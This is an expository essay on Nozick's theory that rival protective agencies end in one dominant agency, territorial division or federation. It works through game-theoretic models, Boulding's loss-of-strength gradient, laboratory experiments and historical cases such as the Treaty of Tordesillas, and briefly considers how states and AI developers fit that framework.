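# Territorial division and federation as alternatives to a single dominant power: Nozick's protective agencies and AI

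## What three outcomes did Nozick expect from competing protective agencies?

The American philosopher Robert Nozick (1938–2002) expected conflict between private protective agencies to end in victory for a single agency, territorial division or federation. A protective agency is an organisation that defends its clients' rights by force and judges disputes about those rights. Under territorial division, each agency prevails in its own area. Under federation, the agencies stay separate but accept the decisions of a shared court, or shared rules about which of them may judge which case. Nozick was writing about people without a government, but the same outcomes are conceivable wherever several powers compete with no authority above them, including when states and companies compete over artificial intelligence (AI).

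Nozick (1974) described the three outcomes in about two pages near the start of a much longer argument in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. The argument was aimed at individualist anarchists, who held that any state must violate people's rights, because it taxes them and suppresses rival suppliers of protection. As Warren (2026) recounts in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, libertarian anarchists such as the economist Murray Rothbard were already proposing that private firms should sell protection on a market. Nozick accepted this starting point but argued that a minimal state, limited to enforcing contracts and protecting people against force, theft and fraud, would grow out of anarchy without violating anyone's rights, even if nobody set out to found a state.

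### Why people hire protective agencies

Nozick starts from the state of nature, an idea he borrowed from the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke. In it, people have rights but no government to enforce them. Nobody may harm another person's life, health, liberty or possessions, and anyone may defend himself, take compensation from an offender and punish in proportion to the offence.

When people enforce their own rights, they judge their own cases, overestimate the harm they have suffered and punish too much. The other side sees the excess as a new wrong and retaliates. Even a sincere promise to stop does not end the feud, because the other side cannot be sure that the promiser has given up his claim and won't act on it when he gets a good chance. A weak person may also have a valid claim against a strong one but no way to enforce it.

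People can band together for protection. In a simple mutual-protection group, every member answers every other member's call, so everyone is always on duty and the most quarrelsome members make the most use of the rest. When two members quarrel, the group can stay out and risk splitting into factions, or it can find out who is right. Nozick expected the associations that survived to adopt a procedure for judging disputes and to hire specialists to do the work. Entrepreneurs would then sell protection policies at different prices. An agency would refuse to protect a client from reprisals if he had retaliated privately without its permission, and this refusal alone would leave very few private feuds among its clients.

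Later in the book, Nozick used numbers to illustrate the incentive to join an agency. Two people each choose between staying out of all agencies and joining one while trying to stop the other person from joining a different one. Each cell lists the first person's benefit, then the second person's.

| | Second person joins | Second person stays out |
|---|---|---|
| First person joins | 5, 5 | 10, 0 |
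| First person stays out | 0, 10 | x, x |

As long as x is below 10, each person does better by joining, whatever the other does. Joining brings 5 instead of 0 if the other joins, and 10 instead of x if the other stays out. So both join. The result is an equilibrium, meaning that no party gains by changing its own behaviour while the others keep to theirs. If x is between 5 and 10, however, both people would have been better off with no agencies, and Nozick remarked that the state would then be the unfortunate outcome of a prisoner's dilemma rather than the cure for it. An equilibrium is stable only if it survives ordinary shocks, such as one party growing stronger, and not every equilibrium does.

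### When two agencies reach different verdicts

Suppose a client of one agency accuses a client of another of theft. If both agencies reach the same verdict, they have little to dispute except who collects the penalty. If one finds the accused guilty and the other finds him innocent, the first will try to punish someone the second has agreed to defend. Nozick thought only three outcomes of such conflicts were worth considering.

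The agencies may fight, and the same one may win every time. The loser's clients then have poor protection in any quarrel with the winner's clients, so they switch to the winner. That agency becomes the dominant protective agency, which reliably wins its conflicts with all others in the area.

In another outcome, each agency may win the battles it fights close to its own centre of power. Nozick referred to the economist Kenneth Boulding, whose loss-of-strength gradient describes how usable force declines with distance from its base. Clients of one agency who live where the other prevails either move or switch agencies. Nozick expected about as much conflict at the border between the two territories as at a border between states.

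Or the agencies may be evenly matched, with clients who live intermingled and deal with one another often. The agencies may fight frequently, each winning about half the time, or foresee that they would. Either way, they agree to let a third judge or court decide cases in which their verdicts differ. They might instead agree on rules about which agency has jurisdiction in which circumstances. Neighbours can then keep different agencies under one system of appeals. Nozick treated the federated agencies as "in essence" one agency, a step that his critics contest.

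Nozick expected anarchy to give way to something very like "a minimal state or a group of geographically distinct minimal states". He claimed that one agency or federation would prevail in each area, not that one would prevail in the world. Territorial division is therefore a real alternative to a single global power, but it does little for a person who dislikes the agency that runs their territory, since they still face a single power and can escape it only by moving.

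In Nozick's account, the dominant agency stops anyone from judging or punishing its clients by methods it considers unreliable, and nobody else in the area is strong enough to impose the same test on the agency. It becomes the final arbiter for its clients without claiming a special right to that role. Nozick added that the agency owes compensation to the people it stops from enforcing their own rights, and that the least expensive way to compensate them is to protect them too. He called an agency that does this a minimal state.

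### Why the market for protection concentrates

Many markets support a best product and several lesser ones, because the lesser ones are still useful. The owner of a second-best car, for example, can still drive to work. Nozick asked why the market for protection should instead tend towards monopoly without any help from a government. His answer was that the value of protection against other people depends on how strong those people are. Agencies compete by fighting as well as by price, so the client of a second-best agency has no effective protection when his opponent has hired the best one.

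The disadvantage of using the weaker agency grows as its clients leave. Suppose disputes arise at random across the population and one agency always wins. When that agency has half the population as clients, a client of the weaker agency faces it in half of his disputes. When it has nine tenths, he faces it in nine disputes out of ten. Every departure makes staying worse for the remaining clients, and the weaker agency also loses the fees of those who leave. Nozick called this a "declining spiral".

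The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* gives a gentler reading of the argument, in which a large agency attracts clients because it can settle disputes among them more cheaply than two agencies can settle a dispute with each other. That would also favour large agencies. But two agencies could get much of the same saving by agreeing on an arbitrator, so on this reading federation relieves the pressure to concentrate. If agencies instead attract clients by winning fights, the pressure lasts as long as one agency is stronger and willing to use its strength.

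People quarrel mostly with those who live and trade near them, rather than at random as the argument had assumed. A client therefore needs an agency that is strong nearby, and the spiral towards one dominant agency can finish in one region without affecting the next. Nozick did not say where it would stop. Davidson (1977), in *Note on Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, objected that Nozick had simply assumed boundaries after observing the borders of existing states. Clients of different agencies can come into conflict over any distance, and a dominant agency would seem to have as much reason to absorb the people just beyond its edge as those just inside it, until it protected the whole earth. Mises Wire's *Nozick and the Minimal State* similarly argues that if clients really do cascade towards the winner, it is hard to see why they would stop before nearly everyone has joined. The only limit Nozick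 offered is that force weakens with distance. Where force is easy to use at a distance, his argument for concentration points towards a single agency over a much larger area.

### Three agencies that beat one another in a circle

In the cases so far, one agency is stronger than another, in general or in some place, or the two are equal. But agencies can't always be ranked by strength. In a note, Nozick asked readers to show that each area would still end up with one agency or a federation even if the relation "wins almost all the battles with" were connected and nontransitive, but he printed no solution. Connected means that in any pair of agencies, one beats the other. Nontransitive means that A can beat B, and B can beat C, without A beating C. With three agencies, the only pattern that fits is a circle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, as in rock, paper, scissors.

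No agency wins out here as clients move between them. Suppose again that disputes arise at random, and that A has 40 per cent of the population while B and C have 30 per cent each. A client of A would beat 30 per cent of the population and lose to another 30 per cent, a client of B would beat 30 and lose to 40, and a client of C would beat 40 and lose to 30. C offers the best protection, so clients drift towards C. But as C grows, membership of B becomes more valuable, because B beats C. Clients then drift towards B, and later towards A.

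In general, if the agencies' shares are a, b and c, the net advantage of belonging to A is b − c, of belonging to B is c − a, and of belonging to C is a − b. These advantages add up to zero, so if each agency's proportional growth rate equals its advantage, the product a × b × c stays constant. No agency can then lose its whole share or take the whole market. An equal split is an equilibrium because no client gains by moving, but after a shock the shares circle around the equal split without returning to it.

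War could break the circle. If A destroys B, it removes the only agency able to beat C, and C then beats A. One agency remains, as Nozick said it would, but it is C, which stayed out of the first war. If A's managers foresee this, they will spare B, and by the same reasoning B will spare C and C will spare A. The three might then remain in a wary stand-off for a long time, with no winner and no court. Growth could also break the circle, if strength depends on revenue and A grows large enough to beat C.

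Federation is also possible, though harder to reach than between two equal agencies. Suppose the winner of each dispute gains v, the loser loses v, and each side loses k in every battle. An agency that fights each of its rivals once has one win and one loss, so it ends up 2k behind. A neutral court that found for each side half the time would leave it even, apart from the court's fees, so all three agencies would gain from a court that covered all three. A and B could not agree on a court by themselves unless k exceeded v, because A gets v − k from fighting B and, on average, nothing from the court. The agreement has to include C, so that A gives up its sure wins over B in exchange for C's promise to give up its sure wins over A.

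Nozick's conclusion therefore follows only if we also assume a war fought until one side is defeated, a change in relative strength, or a bargain that includes everyone at once. Without one of these, three separate agencies can keep operating in the same area with no common judge.

### Good faith, outlaw agencies and the doubt about dominance

Nozick assumed throughout that each agency tries in good faith to keep within Locke's law of nature. Honest agencies can still fight, because they may sincerely reach different verdicts. Nozick called an agency that simply attacks people an outlaw agency. He suggested that other agencies might unite against it, or that people might refuse to deal with its clients. He had little confidence in such a boycott, because it would work only if people could find out who the clients were, and it would require individuals to give something up while the outlaw's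 more extensive coverage still attracted buyers.

Nozick was more hopeful about legitimacy, which he thought would make things harder for an outlaw agency than for a state. Citizens who accept a state's authority pay its taxes and fight its battles partly from a sense of duty, but the victims of an open plunderer feel no such duty. This argument applies only to an agency that plunders without a plausible claim of justice. An agency that could present its attacks as law enforcement might do considerably better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes outlaws from agencies that mean well but use risky procedures. On Nozick's account, a dominant agency may suppress outlaws outright but must compensate well-meaning, risky agencies for restricting them.

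Rothbard, in a chapter republished by Mises Daily as *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*, thought that the battles contradicted the assumption of good faith, since at least one side in any battle must be the aggressor. A fair answer is that the two sides may sincerely disagree about the facts. His economic argument is stronger. War is expensive and frightens clients away, so firms would name arbitrators in advance, and a dominant agency was "not very likely" to emerge. Nozick had shown no economy of scale in protection. Rothbard cited the competing courts at the medieval fairs of Champagne, the rival jurists and protection agencies of Ireland before the Cromwellian conquest, and the more than 23,000 professional arbitrators then working in the United States. The arbitrators are weak evidence because they work in a country where the state can enforce a judgment on an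 unwilling party. The two older cases are closer to a state of nature. If Rothbard described them correctly, several courts can share an area for centuries.

Warren accepts that a dominant agency could arise but thinks stalemates or stable markets are more likely. David Gordon, a senior fellow at the libertarian Mises Institute, likewise calls its formation "predictively uncertain". Davidson imagined dozens or a thousand specialised firms, some protecting only long-haul truckers and others only valuable gems, all affiliated to one appeals body. These critics mostly wanted the market in protection to survive, but they are right that Nozick described a mechanism without proving that it must operate. The mechanism is most plausible where one agency can beat another cheaply and repeatedly, and least plausible where fighting costs more than the disputes are worth.

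### Who the agencies would be in AI

In the competition over AI, states fit the role of protective agency best. They have armed forces and courts, and each claims a monopoly on coercion within its territory, which is close to how philosophers in this debate define a state. Nozick compared the border between two agencies to a border between states, and a world of separate states already resembles territorial division, though his assumption of good faith is much harder to apply to governments. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, compete for customers as protective agencies do, but they have no armed force. A developer can cut off a customer or deny a rival the use of its models, but it cannot arrest anyone or defend its data centres against an army, and it depends on a state's courts and police to enforce its contracts. Developers are therefore more like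 the agencies' clients and suppliers than like agencies. That would change if a developer's models gave it a means of coercion that its government could not match.

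## When can two agencies hold separate territories?

Nozick discussed territorial division in only a few lines, relying on chapter 12 of Boulding's *Conflict and Defense* (1962). That chapter's simple model of two rival powers gives an exact condition for both to survive.

### Where the border falls

Put agency A at one end of a line and agency B at the other, a distance d apart. At home, A has strength S_A and B has strength S_B. Each loses c units of strength for every unit of distance from its base, so c measures how steep the loss-of-strength gradient is. At a point x units from A's base, A can use a force of S_A − cx. B's base is d − x away from that point, so B can use S_B − c(d − x). The border lies where the two forces are equal:

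S_A − cx = S_B − c(d − x)

Solving for x gives the border's distance from A's base:

x = d/2 + (S_A − S_B)/(2c)

Two equally strong agencies meet halfway. If A is stronger, the border moves towards B, and it moves further when c is small. B keeps some territory only if the border falls short of its base, that is, if x is less than d. This simplifies to:

S_A − S_B < cd

The left side is A's lead in strength, and the right side is the strength A loses on the way to B's base. B survives if that loss is greater than A's lead.

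| A's home strength | B's home strength | Distance | Loss per unit of distance | A's strength on reaching B's base | Border, measured from A's base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 50 | 1 | 50 | 35 |
| 100 | 80 | 50 | 0.3 | 85 | none; A prevails everywhere |
| 140 | 80 | 50 | 1 | 90 | none; A prevails everywhere |

In the top row, each agency has a strength of 65 at the border, and B is safe at its base, where it has 80 against A's 50. In the middle row, both agencies are as strong at home as before, but they lose less strength with distance, so A reaches B's base with 85 and can beat B. In the bottom row, the gradient is as steep as in the top row, but A has grown strong enough to beat B at B's base despite the distance. With these numbers, B is safe if c stays above 0.4 or, when c is 1, if A's strength stays below 130.

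Territorial division therefore requires force to weaken with distance. When the gradient is flatter, a smaller shock, such as the growth of one side, can end the division. When c is 1, A would need 30 more units of strength to overrun B. When c is 0.5, the border lies at 45 and A would need only 5 more.

Demarest, Welch and Bartles (2016), in *Risk Distance*, describe Boulding's diagram as an obvious simplification of the Cold War, with the United States as A and the Soviet Union as B. Boulding concluded, with many qualifications, that stationing forces in Europe was a more reasonable way to improve America's relative strength than adding to its total power. The formula shows why. If forward bases let A cover the first 20 units of distance without loss, A reaches B's base with 70 instead of 50, and the border moves from 35 to 45, as it would if A had added 20 units at home. Demarest and colleagues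 add that B could push the border back towards A with a smaller build-up than A's. That works only if B also loses less strength in transit, because with fixed gradients the border depends on the difference between home strengths.

### Whether distance still weakens force

Boulding thought that the gradient was flattening. In *The Meaning of the Twentieth Century* (1964) he described a military revolution that had made armed forces much cheaper to transport and brought "an enormous increase in the range of the deadly projectile". Both changes lower c. In the model, every fall in c moves the border between unequal agencies towards the weaker one, even though transport becomes cheaper for both. If the agencies are equally strong, the border stays halfway between them however low c falls.

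The American strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1968), in *Strength, Interest and New Technologies*, went further and denied that strength had ever declined in simple proportion to distance. Studies of military supply had found that both sides in a distant war could usually carry far more to the region than they could move within it. Local conditions such as harbours, roads, railways, terrain and climate set the limit. The United States could deliver four times as much to the border between Thailand and Laos from 8,500 miles away as China could from 450 miles. If the Korean War had been 2,000 miles further from American supplies, its annual cost would have risen by less than 0.3 per cent.

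These figures measure supply, only one part of strength, and they describe an unusually rich country with a large fleet. Wohlstetter was also arguing against American isolationism, though he conceded that the United States might fight some wars badly almost anywhere, especially revolutionary ones. But the figures are a good reason not to measure distance in miles. In *War Without Pain, and Other Models*, a review of Boulding's book, the economist Thomas Schelling (1963) remarked that one could measure distance directly in transport costs.

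On that measure, a short stretch of difficult terrain can weaken a force as much as a long journey. When c is 0.3, A overruns B. But if a mountain range 45 units from A's base takes 10 units of strength from any force crossing it, A has 86.5 on its own side and only 76.5 on the far side, where B has 78.5. The border settles on the mountains, and B survives even though forces lose little strength moving anywhere else.

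The strategy writer Patrick Porter calls the belief that distance no longer matters a dangerous fallacy, and wants Western governments to choose their distant commitments more selectively. Scholars also still use Boulding's gradient. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) applies it to the long dispute over whether equal or unequal power is more likely to set off military conflict.

Much of this disagreement probably comes from treating destruction and government as the same use of force. A missile can destroy a building on another continent with little loss of effect. But a protective agency also has to find suspects, hold trials, collect compensation and protect clients every day, which requires people on the spot whom it can supply and relieve. The gradient may therefore be nearly flat for destroying things but steep for governing people. Software can be sent any distance with almost no effort,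 so between AI powers something other than distance would have to keep the gradient steep.

### Survival without the strength to win

Boulding's condition covers whether A could beat B at home, but not whether A would find the attempt worthwhile. Schelling criticised the model for not spelling out what each side stood to gain or lose. He recalled the Battle of St. Jakob an der Birs in 1444, when a Swiss force attacked an invading French army fifteen times its size. The Swiss died, but they killed twice their own number first, and the French commander took his army home. The Swiss had lost on any measure of strength, but they had inflicted too many losses for conquest to be worthwhile, and their reputation for doing so protected them afterwards.

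A country too weak to resist its enemy alone can also survive if a third country deters that enemy. Schelling pointed to an older model of this kind by the political scientist Quincy Wright, and doubted that any model with only two countries could explain how the Americans won independence from Britain.

Uncertainty has the opposite effect. Boulding's two powers know exactly where each would win, so neither has a reason to advance past the border. Real governments have to guess, and Schelling noted that the model leaves out gambles such as Germany's attempt at a quick victory over France in 1914. He also cited the Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz on armies that advance too far. When they lose momentum in enemy territory, they usually have to retreat and can't settle along a new frontier.

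### An experiment with five battlefields

In Boulding's model, whichever side is stronger at a place holds it. Adamson and Kimbrough (2018), in *The Supply Side Determinants of Territory and Conflict*, let each side choose whether to fight for a place and how hard, so one side holds a place exclusively only if the other decides to stay away. A side that enters pays a fixed cost, plus a cost per unit of effort that rises with distance from its base. If both enter, they divide the prize in proportion to their efforts.

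If both sides enter and their effort costs p and q per unit, the first side gets a share q/(p + q) of the prize. After paying for its effort, it is left with the prize times the square of that share. Entering is worthwhile only if this amount exceeds the entry cost.

The researchers tested the theory on 144 participants at Chapman University in California. Participants competed in pairs over five battlefields arranged in a line, with one player's base at each end. Each battlefield was worth 2,000 units of experimental money. A unit of effort cost 3 at a player's own base and 6, 9, 12 and 15 at successively more distant battlefields. Entry cost either 10 or 350 per battlefield, and everyone played 16 rounds at each price.

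At the opponent's base, a player pays 15 for effort that costs the opponent 3. The player's share is therefore one sixth. Squaring that share and multiplying by 2,000 gives about 56, which justifies an entry cost of 10 but not one of 350. The same calculation gives 222 at the next battlefield and 500 in the middle. Both players should therefore fight everywhere if entry costs 10, but if it costs 350, the middle is the only battlefield worth entering for both.

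Even then, the distant player should enter some of the time in equilibrium. If they never did, the home player would stop spending on defence, and an attack would become profitable again. The home player spends just enough to make entering and staying away equally attractive to the distant player. The table compares these predictions with how often players entered in the last five rounds at each price, when they knew all the rules and met a new opponent each round.

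| Battlefield | Entry cost 10: predicted | Entry cost 10: observed | Entry cost 350: predicted | Entry cost 350: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 100% | 98% | 100% | 94% |
| Next to the opponent's base | 100% | 93% | 70% | 64% |
| Opponent's base | 100% | 77% | 28% | 43% |

As predicted, many players stayed out of their opponent's territory when entry was expensive, though the opponent's base was still entered in more than two rounds out of five. Half of the participants played a different version, in which they faced the same opponent throughout and had to learn from experience how effort affected the division of the prize. They behaved much the same way, and their rate of entry into the opponent's base fell from about 75 to 48 per cent when the price went up.

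The entry cost would not have produced territories without a gradient. If effort had cost both players 9 everywhere, each would have kept 500 at every battlefield before paying the entry cost of 350, so both would have fought over all five. *The supply side determinants of territory* (Adamson and Kimbrough, 2023), the published version of the study, likewise found that the two kinds of cost work together to make exclusive territories more likely. It offers this as a reason why new means of transport have historically led to new borders.

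Keeping these borders reduced the players' earnings. In equilibrium each player earns 3,006 per round when entry costs 10, and only 1,303 when it costs 350. If the players had instead agreed to keep two battlefields each and split the middle one with hardly any effort, each would have earned about 3,950 even at the higher entry cost. Most of the difference comes from the effort players put into winning or guarding ground that they could have divided by agreement.

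Grossman (2003), in *Fifty-four Forty or Fight!*, an economic analysis of territorial disputes between states, distinguishes between unfortified borders, peaceful but fortified borders, and armed conflict. Whether states can credibly agree to leave a border unfortified depends on how effective one side's spending on arms is compared with the other's, and on how much weight they give to the costs of future wars. Two sides that divide territory may therefore keep the peace but spend much of what they hoped to gain from the division on fortifying the border.

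Equality seems to help people keep their territories separate. In a related laboratory experiment, *Territory in the State of Nature*, equally strong participants chose ranges that overlapped less than the theory predicted when resources were symmetric. When resources were skewed, rivals' ranges engulfed more of the weaker participants' ranges than predicted.

Unlike governments, players in the Chapman experiment could not lose a base, destroy an opponent or use the winnings of one round to grow stronger in the next. The researchers also paid each participant for a single round drawn at random, which they acknowledge probably weakened the incentive to build up a truce. The experiment is good evidence that people respond to the costs of projecting force roughly as the theory predicts. It does not show whether a state would survive for long beside a stronger one, because every player's survival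 was guaranteed.

### Protective associations without geography

Smith, Skarbek and Wilson (2012), in *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict*, tested Nozick's account of protective associations in an experiment with no distances between participants. They recruited 72 undergraduates at George Mason University for 12 sessions of six people each. Participants started with 19 to 29 units, depending on their quiz score, and could use each unit to earn money, to attack or to defend. An attack with 6 units against a defence of 3 had a two-thirds chance of taking a unit that was earning money for its owner. In six of the sessions, participants could form groups. A group pooled its members' defences automatically, and members could lend one another their attacking units and talk in private.

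The researchers expected groups to reduce plunder, so that more units would go into earning, and expected a single group to eventually absorb everyone. On average, 27.7 per cent of units were earning money in the sessions with groups, compared with 35.1 per cent in those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. There was also no steady movement towards one group. In two of the six sessions, two separate groups lasted for most of the 40 minutes.

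In one of those two sessions, the groups had three members each. After a long period of attacks, one participant proposed in the public chat that everyone stop. Another asked the rival group to take its units out of attack first, as a sign of good faith, and one group planned to retaliate if the other broke its word. Eventually every unit was earning money. The groups had no court or border between them, but they were similar in size and both understood the threat of retaliation.

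In another session all six participants joined the same group, and the plundering continued until the group fell apart. This was probably largely because pooled units did not count when one member attacked another, and nobody could expel a member. Unlike Nozick's associations, these groups could not judge quarrels between members or withdraw protection from offenders, so a group that included all six participants gave them no protection from each other. Smith and colleagues suspected that groups also encouraged a tribal attitude. Participants said "they" and "them" about ten times per session when groups were possible and about twice when they were not. Someone proposed a general truce in all six sessions without groups, but in only three of the six with groups.

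The gradient in this experiment was flat, because anyone could attack anyone else at the same cost. Under Boulding's model, two powers could then both survive only if they were equally strong. Two groups nevertheless lasted, which is evidence against the idea that a single winner must emerge quickly, at least among six people over 40 minutes. It is not evidence for territorial division, because the experiment had no territory. The groups were also more like Nozick's outlaw agencies than his honest ones, and even less like states with armies, laws and populations that cannot simply leave.

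### Why clients near a border would not mix

Davidson, who complained that Nozick took borders for granted, also asked what would stop clients living near a border, in the gradient between two agencies, from switching as they pleased, since the agency that gained their business would be unlikely to object. A rival could also buy a strip of land inside the dominant agency's territory and open a branch there, and forbidding the sale would violate the owner's rights.

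Boulding's model supplies part of an answer. In the example with a border 35 units from A's base, A has a strength of 66 against B's 64 at 34 units, and the figures are reversed at 36. A small advantage passes from one agency to the other at the border, as it must somewhere if both lose strength with distance. B would gain little from a strip of land inside A's territory. At a branch 10 units from A's base, B could muster only 40 against A's 90, so the branch would be of little use to clients who want protection against A's clients.

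But a lead of 66 to 64 is hardly dominance. Suppose that each agency's chance of winning a fight is proportional to its strength at that spot, much as in the two experiments. A then wins only 51 per cent of fights 34 units from its base. A wins at least 60 per cent only within 22 units of its base, and B only within 2 units of its own. In the 26 units between, more than half of the whole distance, neither agency is much better than the other, and clients could choose either for its price or for how it treats them. When c is 0.5, B wins less than 60 per cent of fights even at its own base.

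Davidson is therefore right about a wide band around the border, unless small advantages in strength decide nearly every fight. Within the band, the agencies are close to evenly matched and their clients intermingle, and Nozick expected agencies to federate under these conditions. Rules about jurisdiction would be most useful there, even if each agency rules its own heartland alone.

States avoid this mixing by agreeing on a border and forbidding foreign police and courts to operate on their side of it. Nozick's agencies have less freedom to do this, because even a dominant agency has no evident right to stop people from hiring an honest and reliable competitor. Boulding's model can explain why a border exists but doesn't justify closing it, so Davidson's objection stands on that point.

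### A line that outsiders crossed

Two powers can also agree to divide territory where neither yet has much force. On 7 June 1494, at Tordesillas in Castile, the Spanish monarchs and the king of Portugal divided the newly discovered lands beyond Europe along a line 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands. Portugal could claim lands east of the line, and Spain those to the west. Neither the people already living in these lands nor any other European ruler had a part in the agreement.

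The arrangement worked fairly well between the two signatories. Nobody could measure longitude accurately, so the position of the line was uncertain, and the treaty did not specify where it ran on the far side of the globe. When both crowns claimed the Moluccas, the spice islands of what is now Indonesia, they settled the dispute with another treaty in 1529, under which Portugal paid Spain 350,000 ducats. Each crown had profitable territory of its own to develop and would have had to cross an ocean to attack the other's.

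The trouble came from France, England and the Netherlands, which had not agreed to the treaty. King Francis I of France reportedly asked to see the clause in Adam's will that excluded him from a share of the world. The cost of the voyage had held these powers back, and once their ships could make it regularly, the treaty gave them no reason to stay at home. French settlers occupied an island in the bay of Rio de Janeiro in 1555. The English founded Jamestown in Virginia, on Spain's side of the line, in 1607 and took Jamaica from Spain in 1655. The Dutch held north-eastern Brazil from 1630 to 1654 and captured Malacca, a Portuguese port in Asia, in 1641.

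How well the signatories kept their shares depended largely on their strength in each territory. Portugal drove the French from Rio de Janeiro and the Dutch from Brazil, where it had settlers who could fight. Spain kept Mexico and Peru, the centres of its empire, but could not keep rivals out of the North American coast and the smaller Caribbean islands, where it had few people. In Boulding's terms, a division between A and B is stable only if each is stronger in its own territory than any other power that can reach it, and a treaty between A and B does not weaken a third power.

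Portugal's own settlers also crossed the line, moving far into the interior of South America on the Spanish side. In the Treaty of Madrid of 1750, Spain and Portugal gave up the 1494 line and drew a new border based largely on who occupied the land.

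## What would make rival agencies obey a shared court?

Nozick expected evenly matched agencies with intermingled clients to accept a shared court. Such a court has no police or soldiers of its own, so an agency that loses a case will comply only if complying suits it better than fighting. Economists call an agreement self-enforcing if each party keeps it out of self-interest, without an outside enforcer. Obedience to a court can be self-enforcing, but only under fairly narrow conditions.

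### The confrontation game

*Conflict, Cooperation and Competition in Anarchy* (Cowen and Sutter 2005) describes a dispute between two agencies, Able and Baker. A client of Able accuses a client of Baker of violating her rights. Each agency can either challenge, pressing its client's side by force if necessary, or back down. Each would most like to challenge while the other backs down, but each would lose more in a fight than it has at stake in this one dispute.

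Cowen and Sutter only rank the outcomes, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). Averaging the ranks treats them as quantities, and other numbers in the same order would give somewhat different averages. Each cell lists Able's payoff, then Baker's.

| | Baker challenges | Baker backs down |
|---|---|---|
| Able challenges | 1, 1 | 4, 2 |
| Able backs down | 2, 4 | 3, 3 |

If Able challenges, Baker gets 2 by backing down and 1 by fighting, so it backs down. If Baker backs down, Able gets 4 by challenging and 3 by also backing down, so it challenges. These choices are therefore an equilibrium, and so are the reverse choices, where Baker challenges and Able backs down. Game theorists call these equilibria pure because each agency settles on a single action. Mutual backing down is not an equilibrium, because either agency could raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by challenging.

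There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each agency chooses at random. Suppose Baker challenges with probability p. Able gets an average of p + 4(1 − p), or 4 − 3p, from challenging, and 2p + 3(1 − p), or 3 − p, from backing down. Able is willing to choose at random only when these are equal, which happens when p is one half. The same holds for Baker, so each challenges half the time. They fight in a quarter of their disputes, and each gets 2.5 on average.

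Both pure equilibria are peaceful, but neither depends on who is in the right. Cowen and Sutter point out that the victim's agency may be the one that backs down. If the agencies expect many more disputes, each has a stronger reason to fight early to establish the pattern that favours it. An agency that regularly backed down would lose its clients, and the market would concentrate much as Nozick predicted.

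### What a verdict adds

Now suppose an arbitrator looks at the evidence in each dispute, tells one agency to stand firm and the other to back down, and rules for each half the time. An agency gets 4 when it wins and 2 when it loses, an average of 3. The loser knows its rival will stand firm, so disobeying would mean a fight and a payoff of 1 instead of 2. The winner would do worse by backing down. Both therefore obey, even though the arbitrator cannot punish anyone.

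This is a correlated equilibrium. Both agencies base their actions on a signal they can both see, and neither gains by ignoring it while the other follows it. The improvement from 2.5 to 3 comes entirely from avoiding fights, because the two payoffs add up to 6 whenever at least one agency backs down and to 2 when both challenge.

This can work even if the court is biased. If it finds for Able with probability w, Baker gets 4 − 2w on average. Baker still does better by obeying each verdict than by fighting it, and it prefers such a court to the mixed equilibrium as long as Able wins fewer than three quarters of the cases. In *Anarchy and Efficient Law* (1996), Friedman, an economist who defends a market in law enforcement, reached a similar view without using the game. He expected agencies to agree on private courts in advance. Each could threaten to refuse every arbitrator, but each would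 know that the other preferred even rather unfavourable rules to no agreement. Once they had settled on rules, they would seldom reopen them, just as borders do not move whenever one country becomes a little richer. He accepted that the starting point could be very unjust. If such a society had formed in the American South in the 1840s, he thought, slaves might have bargained their way to freedom, but on very bad terms.

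Friedman supported his view that agencies would settle peacefully with figures on American lawsuits. In one study, fewer than 10 per cent of medical malpractice claims went to trial, and in another, 95 per cent of the product liability claims that claimants did not drop ended in a settlement. These figures are good evidence that people avoid expensive contests. But like Rothbard's count of arbitrators, they come from a system in which a state could enforce court rulings, so they are poor evidence that a strong party would obey a court without that enforcement.

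A verdict also leaves the original equilibria in place. If Baker expects Able to challenge any verdict, Baker will back down whatever the arbitrator decides. A verdict matters only if each agency believes that the other will follow it. The economists Bryan Caplan and Edward Stringham argued in 2002 that membership of an arbitration network would be self-enforcing. Cowen and Sutter replied that a network takes far more organisation than a convention such as driving on the right, because its members have to keep agreeing on who belongs, who may arbitrate, which rules apply and what happens to an agency that defies a ruling.

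### When one agency would rather fight

Suppose Able becomes strong enough to raise its payoff from a fight from 1 to 2.5, and nothing else changes. When the arbitrator tells Able to back down, Able now gets 2.5 by fighting and 2 by obeying, so it disobeys. Challenging is now its better choice whatever Baker does. Baker still gets only 1 from a fight, so it backs down, and the only remaining equilibrium gives Able 4 and Baker 2 in every dispute. There is no violence, but the court no longer has any use. Even a court biased towards Able would give it less than 4 on average unless Able won every case.

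Able obeys only if fighting would leave it no better off than losing the case, which here means a payoff of 2 or less. Rough parity between the agencies helps because it tends to make fighting a bad option for both. But equal strength is not enough. If a fight brought each agency 2.5, both would challenge every time, although a court would have given them 3. Cowen and Sutter acknowledge in a note that a society of private agencies would probably be quite violent if agencies always lost little by fighting.

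Whether an agency obeys also depends on the stakes. If losing a particular case would ruin Able, so that backing down was worth only 0.5 to it, Able would fight even for a payoff of 1. Courts between equals are therefore better suited to a long run of moderate disputes than to a single dispute that decides whether an agency survives.

When rival agencies are not evenly matched, an added penalty for disobedience can still make them obey. Able, whose payoff from fighting is 2.5, would obey if the penalty lowered that payoff by at least 0.5.

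### Where the penalty could come from

Future disputes can supply the penalty for disobedience. Suppose that each dispute between Able and Baker counts δ times as much as the one before it, where δ is less than 1 because the relationship might end or because the agencies care less about the distant future. If Able ever disobeys, Baker abandons the court and fights in every later dispute. Able gains 0.5 now, but in each later dispute it gets 2.5 instead of an average of 3. Weighted by δ, these losses of 0.5 add up to 0.5 × δ/(1 − δ), which is at least as large as the gain if δ is one half or more.

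Baker's threat is the weak point, because Baker gets 1 from each of those fights and could get 2 by backing down. If it backs down, Able collects 4 every time, which is more than the court ever gave it, so Able has good reason to wait and see whether Baker keeps fighting. Repeated dealings restrain a strong agency only if the weaker one can bear the losses of continuing to punish it.

Informal sanctions work better where they take little effort to impose and people cannot easily avoid those they have wronged. Friedman cites the legal scholar Robert Ellickson's study of Shasta County, California, where ranchers dealt with straying cattle by custom, ignored the law on the subject, and thought it unneighbourly to go to court. The victim of a careless neighbour would first spread true gossip about him. If that failed, he might haul the animals a long way off for their owner to retrieve, and in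 extreme cases might injure them.

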